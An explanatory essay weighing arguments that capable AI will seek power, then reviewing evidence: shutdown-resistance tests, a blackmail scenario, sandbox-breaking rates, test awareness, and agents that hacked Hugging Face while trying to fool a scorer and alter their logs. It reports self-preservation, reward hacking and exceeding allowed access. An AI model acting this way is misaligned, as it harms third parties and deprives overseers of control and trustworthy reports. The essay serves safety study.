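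Yudkowsky extends this to gambles. Suppose someone values an orange at two apples and a plum at half an apple. They can trade one apple for a coin toss that gives them an orange on heads or three plums on tails. Both results are worth more than an apple, so refusing would be a mistake. If the coin is fair, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 apples. He argues that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must behave as if it weighted utilities by probabilities.

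He adds that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But people may be unable to spot the mistakes a very powerful AI still makes. If so, they would do best to treat it as coherent. Coherence doesn't determine what an agent values, since a diner with coherent preferences can like any topping best.

### What if the diner enjoys the swaps?

The argument assumes that the diner cares about which pizza they end up with. In a 2018 post that *Consequentialism & corrigibility* summarises, Shah pointed out that an agent with preferences over whole histories can behave in any way and still be coherent. For example, Byrnes's customer makes the same trades as Yudkowsky's diner, but enjoys making the waiter run and finds that worth the penny. An observer who sees only the trades can't distinguish the two.

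Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never meant to derive goals from logic alone. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* noted that Yudkowsky specifies what the person wants in his examples, as when he supposes that the administrator cares only about lives. On this reading, we can use coherence arguments to model an agent that already cares about outcomes, but they give no reason to expect an AI to be such an agent.

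In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues against Shah that coherence still pushes agents to consistently make certain outcomes more likely. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also accepts Shah's logic but holds that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. However, such a push would not prove that highly capable agents must have goals about the future, and we would need to know how strong it is.

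A later comment on Shah's post argued that training would remove a preference for circular trades, even though such a preference is logically possible. Reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes gives low scores to agents that waste effort going in circles. Another commenter replied that this is a good argument but a different one from the argument about coherence. The case for danger requires both a reason to think that an agent cares about outcomes and the claim that a competent agent of that kind will seek power. Coherence doesn't show that an agent cares about outcomes, because a perfectly competent agent might want nothing except to act at random. Training might be a reason to think it does, since developers already reward models for results.

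### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley challenges an earlier step in the argument. Writers on AI safety had often cited theorems as showing that an agent risks pursuing dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley examines the cited theorems and finds that none of them shows this.

The best-known coherence theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, sets four conditions on an agent's preferences. We can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet all four. Dominated strategies don't appear in the theorem. Dutch book arguments concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief, not what it wants. The complete class theorem also concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are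 complete and not circular.

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none when a dollar comes with the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Utilities can't represent it, because if the egg and the album had equal utility, the extra dollar would break the tie.

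Such an agent looks easy to exploit. Suppose it has the egg and a dollar, and a trader offers the album for both. The agent has no preference, so it might accept. The trader then offers only the egg for the album, and the agent might accept again, which leaves it a dollar poorer. One critic of Thornley's post thought this supplied the missing theorem, since a trader can always choose which way to swap two things when the agent has no preference between them.

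Thornley's defence is a rule that the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the agent refuses to swap the album for the egg alone. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg alone to the album. Thornley argues that the rule protects agents from every trap of this kind if their strict preferences don't run in circles, they know in advance which trades are coming, and they can work backwards from their later choices.

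A highly capable AI therefore needn't maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. This weakens one argument that such an AI will be dangerous, but incomplete preferences don't make an agent safe. Suppose an agent can get the egg or the album if it keeps running, and nothing if someone switches it off. It can't rank the egg against the album, but it prefers either one to nothing, so it still has a reason to avoid being switched off.

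### Search or imitation

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes makes his main argument without relying on theorems about preferences. He asks how an AI could run an innovative company for years or invent a new field of science. Random actions would practically never achieve these things, so we need to explain how the AI finds actions that do. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that bring them about, or it imitates people who already know what to do.

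Byrnes thinks an AI that searches is ruthless by default, because the search is meant to maximise an objective by any means available. If such a system is told that it's good for a person to be happy, it might consider drugging the person by force. Byrnes says that researchers who built reinforcement learning agents and planning programs in the 2010s or earlier will confirm this from experience. An AI that imitates people isn't ruthless by default, because most people aren't, but he doesn't think imitation can take an AI far beyond what people have already done.

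If language models keep getting their abilities mostly from imitation, they will never become superintelligent, and someone will eventually build superintelligence another way. If someone gets language models to go far beyond human data, they will do it by giving the models the full power of search. In both cases, Byrnes expects a ruthless AI unless researchers first invent a way to prevent it.

He supports the claim about imitation with human history. People have much the same brains as their ancestors in Pleistocene Africa, and nobody gave those ancestors training data about writing or engines. In the comments, he imagines testing AI by sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then checking whether they have built up new sciences as humanity did.

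To succeed, the models would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. Byrnes expects that errors would build up if the models kept whatever seemed right. Suppose each round of additions has a 1 percent chance of introducing an error that nobody corrects. The chance of getting through 300 rounds without one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. He therefore thinks the models would have to select ideas by whether they help to achieve something. Over the centuries, this selection would matter more, and what the models learned from human text would matter less.

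### Could imitation go further?

A commenter objected that people invented writing, so a perfect imitator of people would invent such things too. By this argument, if language models failed in the sealed box, it would show that they imitate people badly, not that imitation has a natural limit. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate Joe today or Joe after a month of studying an abstract branch of mathematics. He thinks it can't imitate the change between the two well enough to copy someone learning a subject that is missing from its training data. From training on the diaries of a thousand students, it would learn the mathematics and the usual misunderstandings, but not the general process of making sense of something new.

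The same commenter had also imagined capable adults who can write but can't remember anything for longer than an hour. By taking obsessive notes, they might still invent almost anything. They would choose their ideas by results, as Byrnes requires, but their ordinary human social instincts would keep them from being ruthless. A model that had learned these instincts from human text might do the same with a store of notes.

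In another form of the objection, an optimist could accept that language models will need much more reinforcement learning, but still expect the resulting agent to have human-like goals when it plans for outcomes, because it started as an imitator of people. The commenter who raised this thought it was possible, but that developers would probably create ruthless agents by accident unless they were very skilful or lucky.

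AI progress since then doesn't settle the dispute. Models have now solved mathematical problems that no person had solved, so they can do more than repeat their training data. But developers train these models both on human text and on results, and success in mathematics doesn't show how much each contributed. Mathematics is also unusual because a computer can check whether a proof is valid. This check can do the selecting that Byrnes has in mind without involving any preference about who controls the world. Nobody has such a check for running a company over five years. Success there depends on customers, rivals and regulators, and gaining influence over them is one way to succeed.

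Byrnes makes a good case that long, original projects require an agent to choose actions at least partly by their results. It is less clear that such an agent must care only about results.

### Would competition favour pure consequentialist agents?

Byrnes discusses several reasons for expecting superintelligent AI to care only about future states. One is that pure consequentialist agents would outcompete mixed ones, and he accepts that the pure agents have an advantage. An AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than an AI that also wants people to remain in control. Similarly, an AI that wants people to flourish can't keep its factories from rusting by removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, as a rival without that goal could.

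Byrnes doubts that this advantage would decide the outcome, because he expects a single superintelligent AI to end up in charge. To take charge, it would need to care about the future enough to stop rivals from appearing, but it could care about other things too. He notes that the mathematician John von Neumann wasn't a pure consequentialist, yet an AI comparable to a million very fast, telepathic copies of von Neumann could surely prevent anyone from building another AI.

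The reply is weaker if no single AI wins. Suppose two AI systems start with equal resources, and the one with fewer scruples grows by 10 percent a year while the other grows by 9 percent. After a century, the less scrupulous one has about two and a half times the other's resources. Whether small advantages have time to add up depends on whether the systems can keep growing side by side and whether people or other AI systems would punish the unscrupulous one.

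### Would an agent's goals about the future crowd out the rest?

Competition could also happen inside a single mind. As a mixed agent reflects on what it wants, its preferences about the future might override the others. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says this is probably wrong or at least overstated, though he isn't certain. He objects to treating "optimization pressure" as an outside force acting on the AI, because an AI optimises what it wants to, by methods it is willing to use.

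Whether a mixed agent stays mixed depends on how it combines its preferences. One critic considered an AI that uses one utility function in some situations and a different one in others. While it is using the first function, the AI has a reason to rewrite its own code so that it always uses that function. An agent that always weighs all its preferences together doesn't have this problem, because it never switches functions. But the critic thought Byrnes should write down the combined function, since it might be so complicated that training would be unlikely to produce it.

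The commenter who mentioned the disgust at picking up insects also pointed out that a rule about an agent's own acts may not pass to a successor. For example, the honest-sales agent in the coffee-machine firm stays honest when a penalty of $30,000 for each of ten lies cuts the dishonest plan's score from $1.4 million to $1.1 million, below the honest plan's $1.2 million. But if only its own lies count, it can build a second agent to tell them. That plan scores $1.4 million, less the cost of building the second agent. If the penalty also covers lies by anything the agent builds, this plan's score falls to $1.1 million or less.

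Greenblatt argued that the problem goes away for values like integrity. Suppose an AI values honesty and loyalty, and its developers ask it to build a successor with the same values and to tell them if it wouldn't really try. It would either do the job properly or admit that it wouldn't. Greenblatt said he would pass on every norm he endorses on reflection, and suggested that a person's future self is a kind of successor.

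The commenter agreed that this AI wouldn't look for loopholes, but pointed out that Greenblatt's example assumes the AI reliably understands what its developers want and wishes to defer to them. Nobody knows how to build these traits so that they survive as the AI learns and becomes more capable. Byrnes suggests giving the AI a preference about the world rather than about itself, such as wanting people to remain in control continuously. A successor that took control away would violate this preference just as much as the original AI would. A stable mixed agent therefore seems possible in principle, but rules of the form "don't do this yourself" are a poor basis for one.

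### How training could create goals nobody intended

The remaining argument for pure consequentialism is that training favours whatever earns the most reward, and the system that earns the most might be one that explicitly pursues reward and cares about nothing else. As training methods improve, real systems would come closer to this extreme. Byrnes thinks that the argument points to something "real and scary" but that its strength depends on the kind of reward.

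Most reward functions score what an agent visibly does and what results from it. Byrnes calls these "behaviorist". They can't distinguish an agent that avoids doing bad things from one that avoids getting caught, and he expects a capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught. He believes that people's brains also reward them based on what they are thinking, and that compassion comes from this. If so, developers might be able to build similar rewards for AI, but the science is at an early stage.

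Rewards can also be wrong in a more obvious way, like the one that led an agent to put a bucket over its head. A program that played Tetris learned to pause the game indefinitely to avoid losing. An AI rewarded for writing code that passes a set of tests can replace the tests with ones that always pass.

Even a correct reward function can produce the wrong goal, as with the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It is easiest to see in an agent that chooses plans using a learned estimate of how good each one is. Training adjusts the estimate until it roughly matches the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ for plans the agent has never tried. Suppose that during training, the sales agent's sales went up whenever it gained access to another of the firm's computer systems. Its estimate may come to rate plans higher for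 gaining access, whether or not they increase sales. When the agent later sees a chance to take over every password in the firm, it could rate that plan highly even if the takeover would ruin sales.

If the agent keeps learning after training, the reward will correct this mistake once the agent has carried out the plan. Byrnes therefore thinks that goal misgeneralisation matters less for such agents than many researchers assume, with two important exceptions. One is an action that nobody can undo, such as the agent copying itself to outside computers or editing its own reward function. The other is an experience that the agent deliberately avoids, as a person might refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to start wanting it. The agent then never receives the reward that would have changed what it wants.

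### How much does training change today's models?

Training on people's ratings changes a language model relatively little, according to *Foom & Doom 2*. It uses far less computation than the first stage of training, and developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier predictions. Without such limits, the model can learn to produce strange outputs that the scoring system wrongly rates highly, such as the word "bean" repeated over and over, which is useless but harmless. Byrnes warns that failures may not be as harmless in future agents that learn all their skills from rewards, because such an agent could be very good at pursuing a strange goal.

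Training on checkable answers uses more computation, but as Byrnes understands it, most of that computation goes into producing attempts and relatively little into changing the model. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he cites three papers from 2025, by Karan and Du, Venhoff and colleagues, and Yue and colleagues, that play down how much this training adds. A commenter replied that developers are using more and more reinforcement learning, so these findings may soon be out of date. The findings also don't settle whether training that adds little ability can still shape a model's goals.

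Signs of this effect had appeared by 2025. Heavy users reported that models trained to reason through problems lied and cheated more than earlier models. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that they had trained models in faulty environments where cheating could succeed. Byrnes describes this as an exchange rate, in which developers gain competence but a larger share of the model's good behaviour becomes merely strategic. Developers can improve the rate by fixing faulty environments, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate the tradeoff.

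User reports of cheating are weak evidence about a model's goals, because a model can cheat out of learned habit without having a long-term goal. But they suggest that training on results can change more than a model's skill. The size of the change probably depends on how much of this training a model gets and how well developers can tell real successes from false ones.

### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks this way of reasoning is too confident. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* summarises the pessimists' argument as follows. Developers train a model on a wide variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with many of them. The model generalises from this and comes to seek power, either for its own sake or as a means to each new task. It then seeks power in the real world, at people's expense.

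Amodei objects that this is a loose argument about incentives mistaken for proof. It assumes that a model pursues a single narrow goal and chooses everything else as a means to it. He says that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex. Models pick up many human-like motives and personalities, or "personas", from human writing, and later training seems mostly to select among these rather than create a new goal. Training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model needn't work out its methods from the goal alone.

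Amodei considers misalignment a real risk but denies that anyone can show from first principles that it is inevitable or even probable. He expects some models to develop strange behaviour that is coherent, persistent and destructive. A model might learn from science fiction that AI systems rebel, decide that people deserve to die because of how they treat animals, or believe that it is in a video game where it must defeat the other players. It might also seek power because it has a power-hungry personality, without having worked out that power is useful.

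One critic of the essay replied that instrumental convergence describes economies, markets, biology and computer security well. If it doesn't describe today's models, that is because they aren't yet very powerful. The critic argued that any AI that could do what people most want from it would show the tendency in some form. And if a developer built a powerful AI without it, somebody else could easily build a stronger one with it.

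A defender of Amodei's position replied that having an incentive is different from acting on it. A capable programming agent might understand that taking over the world would raise its chances of finishing some software. But if training has shaped it to write code, rather than to maximise the probability that the code exists, it may accept the argument and still go on writing code. People often behave this way too. Experts in many fields see the right move at once from long practice, while novices who try to reason from the consequences often get it wrong. The defender admitted, however, that people could not have reached the Moon by habit alone.

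The critic thought everyday human behaviour was the wrong place to look, because people often fail to pursue goals effectively for all sorts of reasons, and that we learn more about what works from fierce competition with few limits on time or resources. Another commenter, borrowing from Yudkowsky, argued that training might not fix an AI's goals. Training can correct a model's false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions. But if a goal differs from the intended one only in situations outside training, nothing goes wrong until those situations arise.

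Amodei's objection is strong against the claim that capable AI must be a pure consequentialist, but weaker against the claim that it will care about the future to a dangerous degree. An agent with dozens of motives can still seek power if one is strong enough. He also observes that models become more coherent over long periods as they get more capable, because longer tasks require it. The critic's strongest point is about competition between developers, but it doesn't establish how much power a model needs to seek to do useful work.

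### Why people can be capable without being ruthless

People are the obvious counterexample to the idea that ability requires ruthlessness. They invented science and industry, and most of them care about more than results. Byrnes agrees, but he thinks their kindness comes from social instincts that evolved, not from intelligence.

On Byrnes's account, people learn and plan by something like reinforcement learning. The brain has a reward function, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which makes food rewarding when a person is hungry and makes pain unpleasant. It also makes most people want to fit in, follow norms and help others. He guesses that the genome builds in compassion and respect for norms using the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code.

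These instincts affect how people see one another. Most people who see a man queuing for ice cream learn where the queue leads and also react to him, perhaps by feeling sorry for him because he looks sad or deciding that queuing there is embarrassing. Byrnes thinks such reactions are so common that people mistake them for a natural result of understanding others. He points out that soldiers and hunters understand the minds of those they are about to kill, and that psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths empathy mostly taught them to fake it better.

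If this is right, the human example shows that a mixed agent can be highly capable, but it gives no reason to expect an AI without similar instincts to become one. A language model may pick up something like these instincts from human writing, but an agent that learned everything from rewards would need them in its reward function. Developers have one advantage over evolution, which is that they will be able to write an AI's drives themselves. Evolution could shape human behaviour only indirectly, by shaping the drives that people learn from. But Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows what to write so that a superintelligent AI wouldn't try to kill everyone.

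## Do today's AI systems behave this way?

AI systems already do some of what instrumental convergence predicts, whether or not more capable systems must have goals about the future. In tests from 2025, language models stopped computers from shutting them down and blackmailed fictional executives. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running inside OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. But an agent can resist shutdown or collect passwords for several reasons, and the argument about consequentialist agents relies on only some of them.

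### Four explanations and what each predicts

Suppose the sales agent in the coffee-machine firm has copied all the firm's passwords to a place the managers can't reach. It may have a long-term goal, such as high sales for the next ten years, and want the passwords so that nobody can interfere. It may only want to finish its current task, such as sending an advertisement by five o'clock, and need one of the passwords to do so. It may be acting out a story, because the managers' emails about replacing it resemble the science fiction in its training text. Or training may have led it to want power for its own sake.

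Instrumental convergence applies both to an agent with a ten-year goal and to one that only wants to send an advertisement, because the passwords are a means to either goal. But the goals have different time horizons, so only the agent with the ten-year goal has reason to keep the passwords after five o'clock, hide them and wait.

| Why the agent seeks power | If a successor will pursue the same goal | Once the task is over | If the situation resembles no familiar story |
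|---|---|---|---|
| Means to a long-term goal | Little reason to resist replacement | Keeps the power for later | No change |
| Means to finishing the present task | Little reason to resist, if the successor will finish it | Has no further use for the power | No change |
| Acting out a story | May resist anyway, as the character would | Depends on the story | Seeks power much less |
| Power for its own sake | Resists, because the successor would have the power instead | Keeps seeking more | No change |

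A model could have more than one of these motives, so the evidence can at best show which one influenced its behavior most in a given case.

### Shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known early tests. In *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

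In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. The models were told to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown, but not which mattered more. In its written reasoning, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting.

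An agent with a long-term goal would have had as much reason to keep running after this clarification as before it, though it might have hidden that reason. The result fits better with a model that is trying to finish its task and, when two orders conflict, follows the one that lets it finish. That is still instrumental convergence on a small scale, as with the warehouse robot and its crate.

Palisade's fuller results, from September 2025, are harder to explain by ambiguity alone. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes interfered with the shutdown despite explicit instructions not to, and the rate reached 97 percent in some versions of the test. Models also resisted more when the prompt mentioned their survival, which shouldn't matter to an agent that only wants to finish some maths problems. They were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers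 put their standing instructions. Palisade's researchers found this surprising, and none of the four explanations accounts for it.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, a model handling email at a fictional company reads that an executive is having an affair and will replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the models behaved well.

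The results so far are what we would expect from models with goals about the future. But in another version, the researchers told the models that the replacement would have the same goal, and many still resorted to blackmail. A warehouse robot that cares only about its crate gains nothing by stopping an equally good robot from taking over, so pursuing a goal can't by itself explain the blackmail. The models may not have believed the message, may have valued their own survival, or may have been playing the part of a cornered AI.

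The scenario does read like a thriller. It puts the secret right next to the threat and leaves the model few other ways to act, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that this could make blackmail unusually salient. But one of their results counts against the simplest version of the story explanation. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in only 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. If it were just acting out a story, it should have been at least as willing to blackmail him when it thought the situation was fictional. The pattern is what we would expect from a model trying to pass tests.

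Later models did much better. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks, and Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) described very little of this behaviour. But the model often said that it seemed to be in a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that suspicion.

### When models suspect a test

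The newest results raise the same difficulty. Anthropic puts its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment) and counts how often they use files or credentials from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did this in 39 percent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November 2026, in 3.1 percent.

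Mythos 5.2 also mentioned more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation.

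To see how much this could matter, suppose a model never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test, and leaves it 39 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 92 percent of scenarios, it will leave the sandbox in

0.08 × 39 percent ≈ 3.1 percent

of them, although its behaviour outside tests hasn't improved at all. Nobody has shown that this is what happened. Opus 5.5 scored about the same while apparently voicing less suspicion, so at least part of the improvement is probably real, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently. But the scores alone can't settle the matter, which makes incidents outside planned tests of alignment more informative.

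### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking skills. Each agent had to exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning.

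OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. But some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and while looking for other ways to pass, agents stuck on them discovered that they could communicate. About 1,200 agents ended up using an unsanctioned message board. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, so they spent the next few days trying to get around that check instead of just submitting the flags. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they had.

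The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for material about how the scorer worked. After one of them found a way in, hundreds stopped what they were doing to join the attack. About 700 took part, including over 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the board. They reached private database records and private code before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release.

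The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack. Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, but one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to data, on the grounds that this would be social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. In Carlsmith's terms, these agents had inhibitions, but mostly weak ones. Only three to six agents in all the transcripts considered alerting a human, and none did.

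### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack around the hour when recruitment peaked. The model labeled the reasons each agent gave, and could assign several to one agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
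| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

About 60 of the agents mainly sought to learn about the scorer, and about 30 mainly sought solutions or records. The investigators had no time to check these motive labels closely, but the overall pattern differs from early accounts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had reported OpenAI's initial explanation that the agents broke in to steal solutions.

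Most of this fits an agent that wants to finish its current task. The agents wanted a passing score and worked backwards from it to whatever might help. The agent that had coordinated much of the work on the board seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found no connection to the benchmark. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would probably have stayed interested, since its group had just gained access to a major company's servers. But the coordinating agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may only have run out of budget.

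Two thirds of the agents were also interested in infrastructure or credentials that could be useful for almost anything. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a commentary on the investigation, counts the agents' wish for more general capability as a clear case of instrumental convergence, and the whole episode as what safety researchers had long predicted. The means were the predicted ones, but the attack is a limited test of the full claim, which concerns agents with very different final goals. These agents were copies of a few models, and nearly all of them wanted to pass the same kind of test.

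The agents' willingness to help one another is harder to explain. Agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tasks, so that others might learn how the scoring worked. Some agents pressured reluctant volunteers. One agent that still had a very large budget agreed to end its run early after reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing a flag too early, and if so, they gave up little. But an agent that cares only about passing its own task gains nothing from helping other agents pass theirs.

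These models may have learned a goal less selfish than "pass my task" and closer to "get tasks passed". An agent with that goal can sensibly end its own run if others benefit enough. This fits Bostrom's observation that a software agent needs some agent with its goal, not necessarily itself, to keep working. Don't Worry About the Vase suggests instead that the agents reasoned as near-copies, each expecting the others to choose as it did, so refusing to contribute would mean nobody contributed. The transcripts don't show which explanation is right, and both could be true.

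An agent with a plan that extended beyond the benchmark would also have had to worry about people discovering it. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent made small test changes to it. But in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. Agents often planned ways around automatic security checks, but they rarely and only weakly discussed hiding from humans, and they made no effort to disguise their reasoning, which investigators later read. This is fairly strong evidence that most of them had no secret long-term plan, but weaker evidence about any single agent, since a few careful ones could have gone undetected.

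A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the discussion site LessWrong pointed out parallels between the agents' messages and "The Terrarium", a story published there in which agents use emotional language to press others, especially those low on budget, to sacrifice themselves. Similar fiction may have taught the models to write about honour and sacrifice, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of agents spent days on the details of a grading program.

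### How much the investigation can show

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators also couldn't run the main model, so they couldn't change one feature of the situation and see whether the behaviour changed. Separating the four explanations would require experiments of this kind. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did one for the shutdown tests by adding one clarification.

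They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, to read most of the transcripts. The commenters found this alarming, and one cited a footnote about an analysis that didn't make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. Others objected that OpenAI could remove non-public material from the report. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

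The benchmark probably made the behaviour more likely. One commenter cited the report's estimate that nobody could exploit 30 to 40 percent of the target programs in the intended way, and noted that impossible tasks are among the most reliable ways to get models to cheat. Hacking is also the assigned task in ExploitGym. So we can't infer from the attack how often agents would do this on an ordinary job. It does show that outcome-based training can make a model determined enough to commit a crime against another company during a hopeless exercise. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) gives a personal view of the case as a major warning shot, and possibly the last one.

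### Other incidents and ordinary use

Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counts the break-in as one of three major incidents. In another, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board for solving tasks together, and made an account that imitated the administrator's. In the third, agents created false human identities and used them to manipulate people during a security evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a rebellious person and obscures what went wrong.

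*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) gives a much more dramatic account, describing swarms of agents that cheated, acquired resources and internet access, and investigated "their own mortality". The closest match in the METR investigation is a project to find out why the agents' computers sometimes crashed and restarted. The agents investigated this partly because a restart might wipe incriminating entries from their transcripts or bring back software they needed for a task. Some accepted the risk of ending their own runs to find out. The agents were cheating resourcefully, and survival mattered mainly as a means to other goals.

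Milder cases are older and more common. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* described models that cheated on its evaluations while aware that their users wouldn't want this, so the cheating wasn't a simple misunderstanding. According to The Decoder, METR has since documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

Such behaviour appears to be rare in ordinary use. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of 5.2, Anthropic reported incidents in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored. In those incidents the model was pursuing the user's task rather than an independent goal, and the monitoring found no long-range strategic deception. Even a rate this low could mean many incidents when a model produces billions of outputs. The figure also covers only what the monitoring could detect, and a model that was good at long-range deception would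 be the hardest to catch.

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, observed that known incidents mostly served goals that people can recognise, or the task at hand, rather than the strange goals that pessimists expect. The 2026 incidents largely continue this pattern. This is somewhat reassuring about current models' goals, but less so about what they will do to achieve them, because a short task with an automatic grader was enough to get hundreds of agents to attack a company unrelated to the task. The pattern could also change with longer tasks. If an agent's task is to keep a business profitable for five years, there is little difference between finishing the task and pursuing a long-term goal.

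### Is instrumental convergence any use as a prediction?

Some people think the 2026 incidents show that instrumental convergence explains too little. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, groups it with other sweeping predictions that people made before they had any data, and says that such predictions have rarely come true. Arepo also finds the concept so unclearly defined that it may never have predicted anything definite, and suspects that nobody can fix this. Arepo thinks that even the most favourable interpretation describes AI behaviour much worse than a good general model should.

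Arepo thinks that safety researchers nonetheless rely heavily on instrumental convergence, both in forecasts of AI takeover and in accounts of the Hugging Face attack. Arepo calls for a framework with a firmer basis, and warns that scenarios based on instrumental convergence may be diverting effort from more useful work or even supporting warlike and nationalistic policies. Arepo doesn't claim to be an expert, and reports recently spending two or three hundred hours on technical AI safety.

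The complaint about vagueness has some merit. After the attack, someone could cite the stolen credentials as confirmation and either ignore the agents that gave up their own runs or say that they too were serving a shared goal. If every outcome counts as confirmation, the concept hasn't predicted anything. Stating in advance what would count against it would fix this. One example is a model that fights replacement by a successor with the same goal, as many models did in Anthropic's blackmail study.

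"Incoherent" is too strong, because Turner's and Tarsney's theorems state exact versions of the claim. But Tarsney, who defends the claim, also doubts that it helps much in predicting behaviour today, which supports Arepo on that point. A LessWrong moderator commenting on the METR report took a position in between. The moderator had expected the broad pattern of clever, deceptive behaviour in the service of an arbitrary goal, but not details such as agents recruiting others to sacrifice themselves. Bostrom, too, had claimed to predict only kinds of action and not their details.

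### Seeking power with no chance of success

Most of the theory assumes that an agent seeks power only when it has some prospect of getting it. Carlsmith makes this explicit in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), where a takeover attempt counts only if the AI sees a realistic chance of success and is reasonably good at judging such chances. This suggests that the danger will arrive only with systems far more capable than today's.

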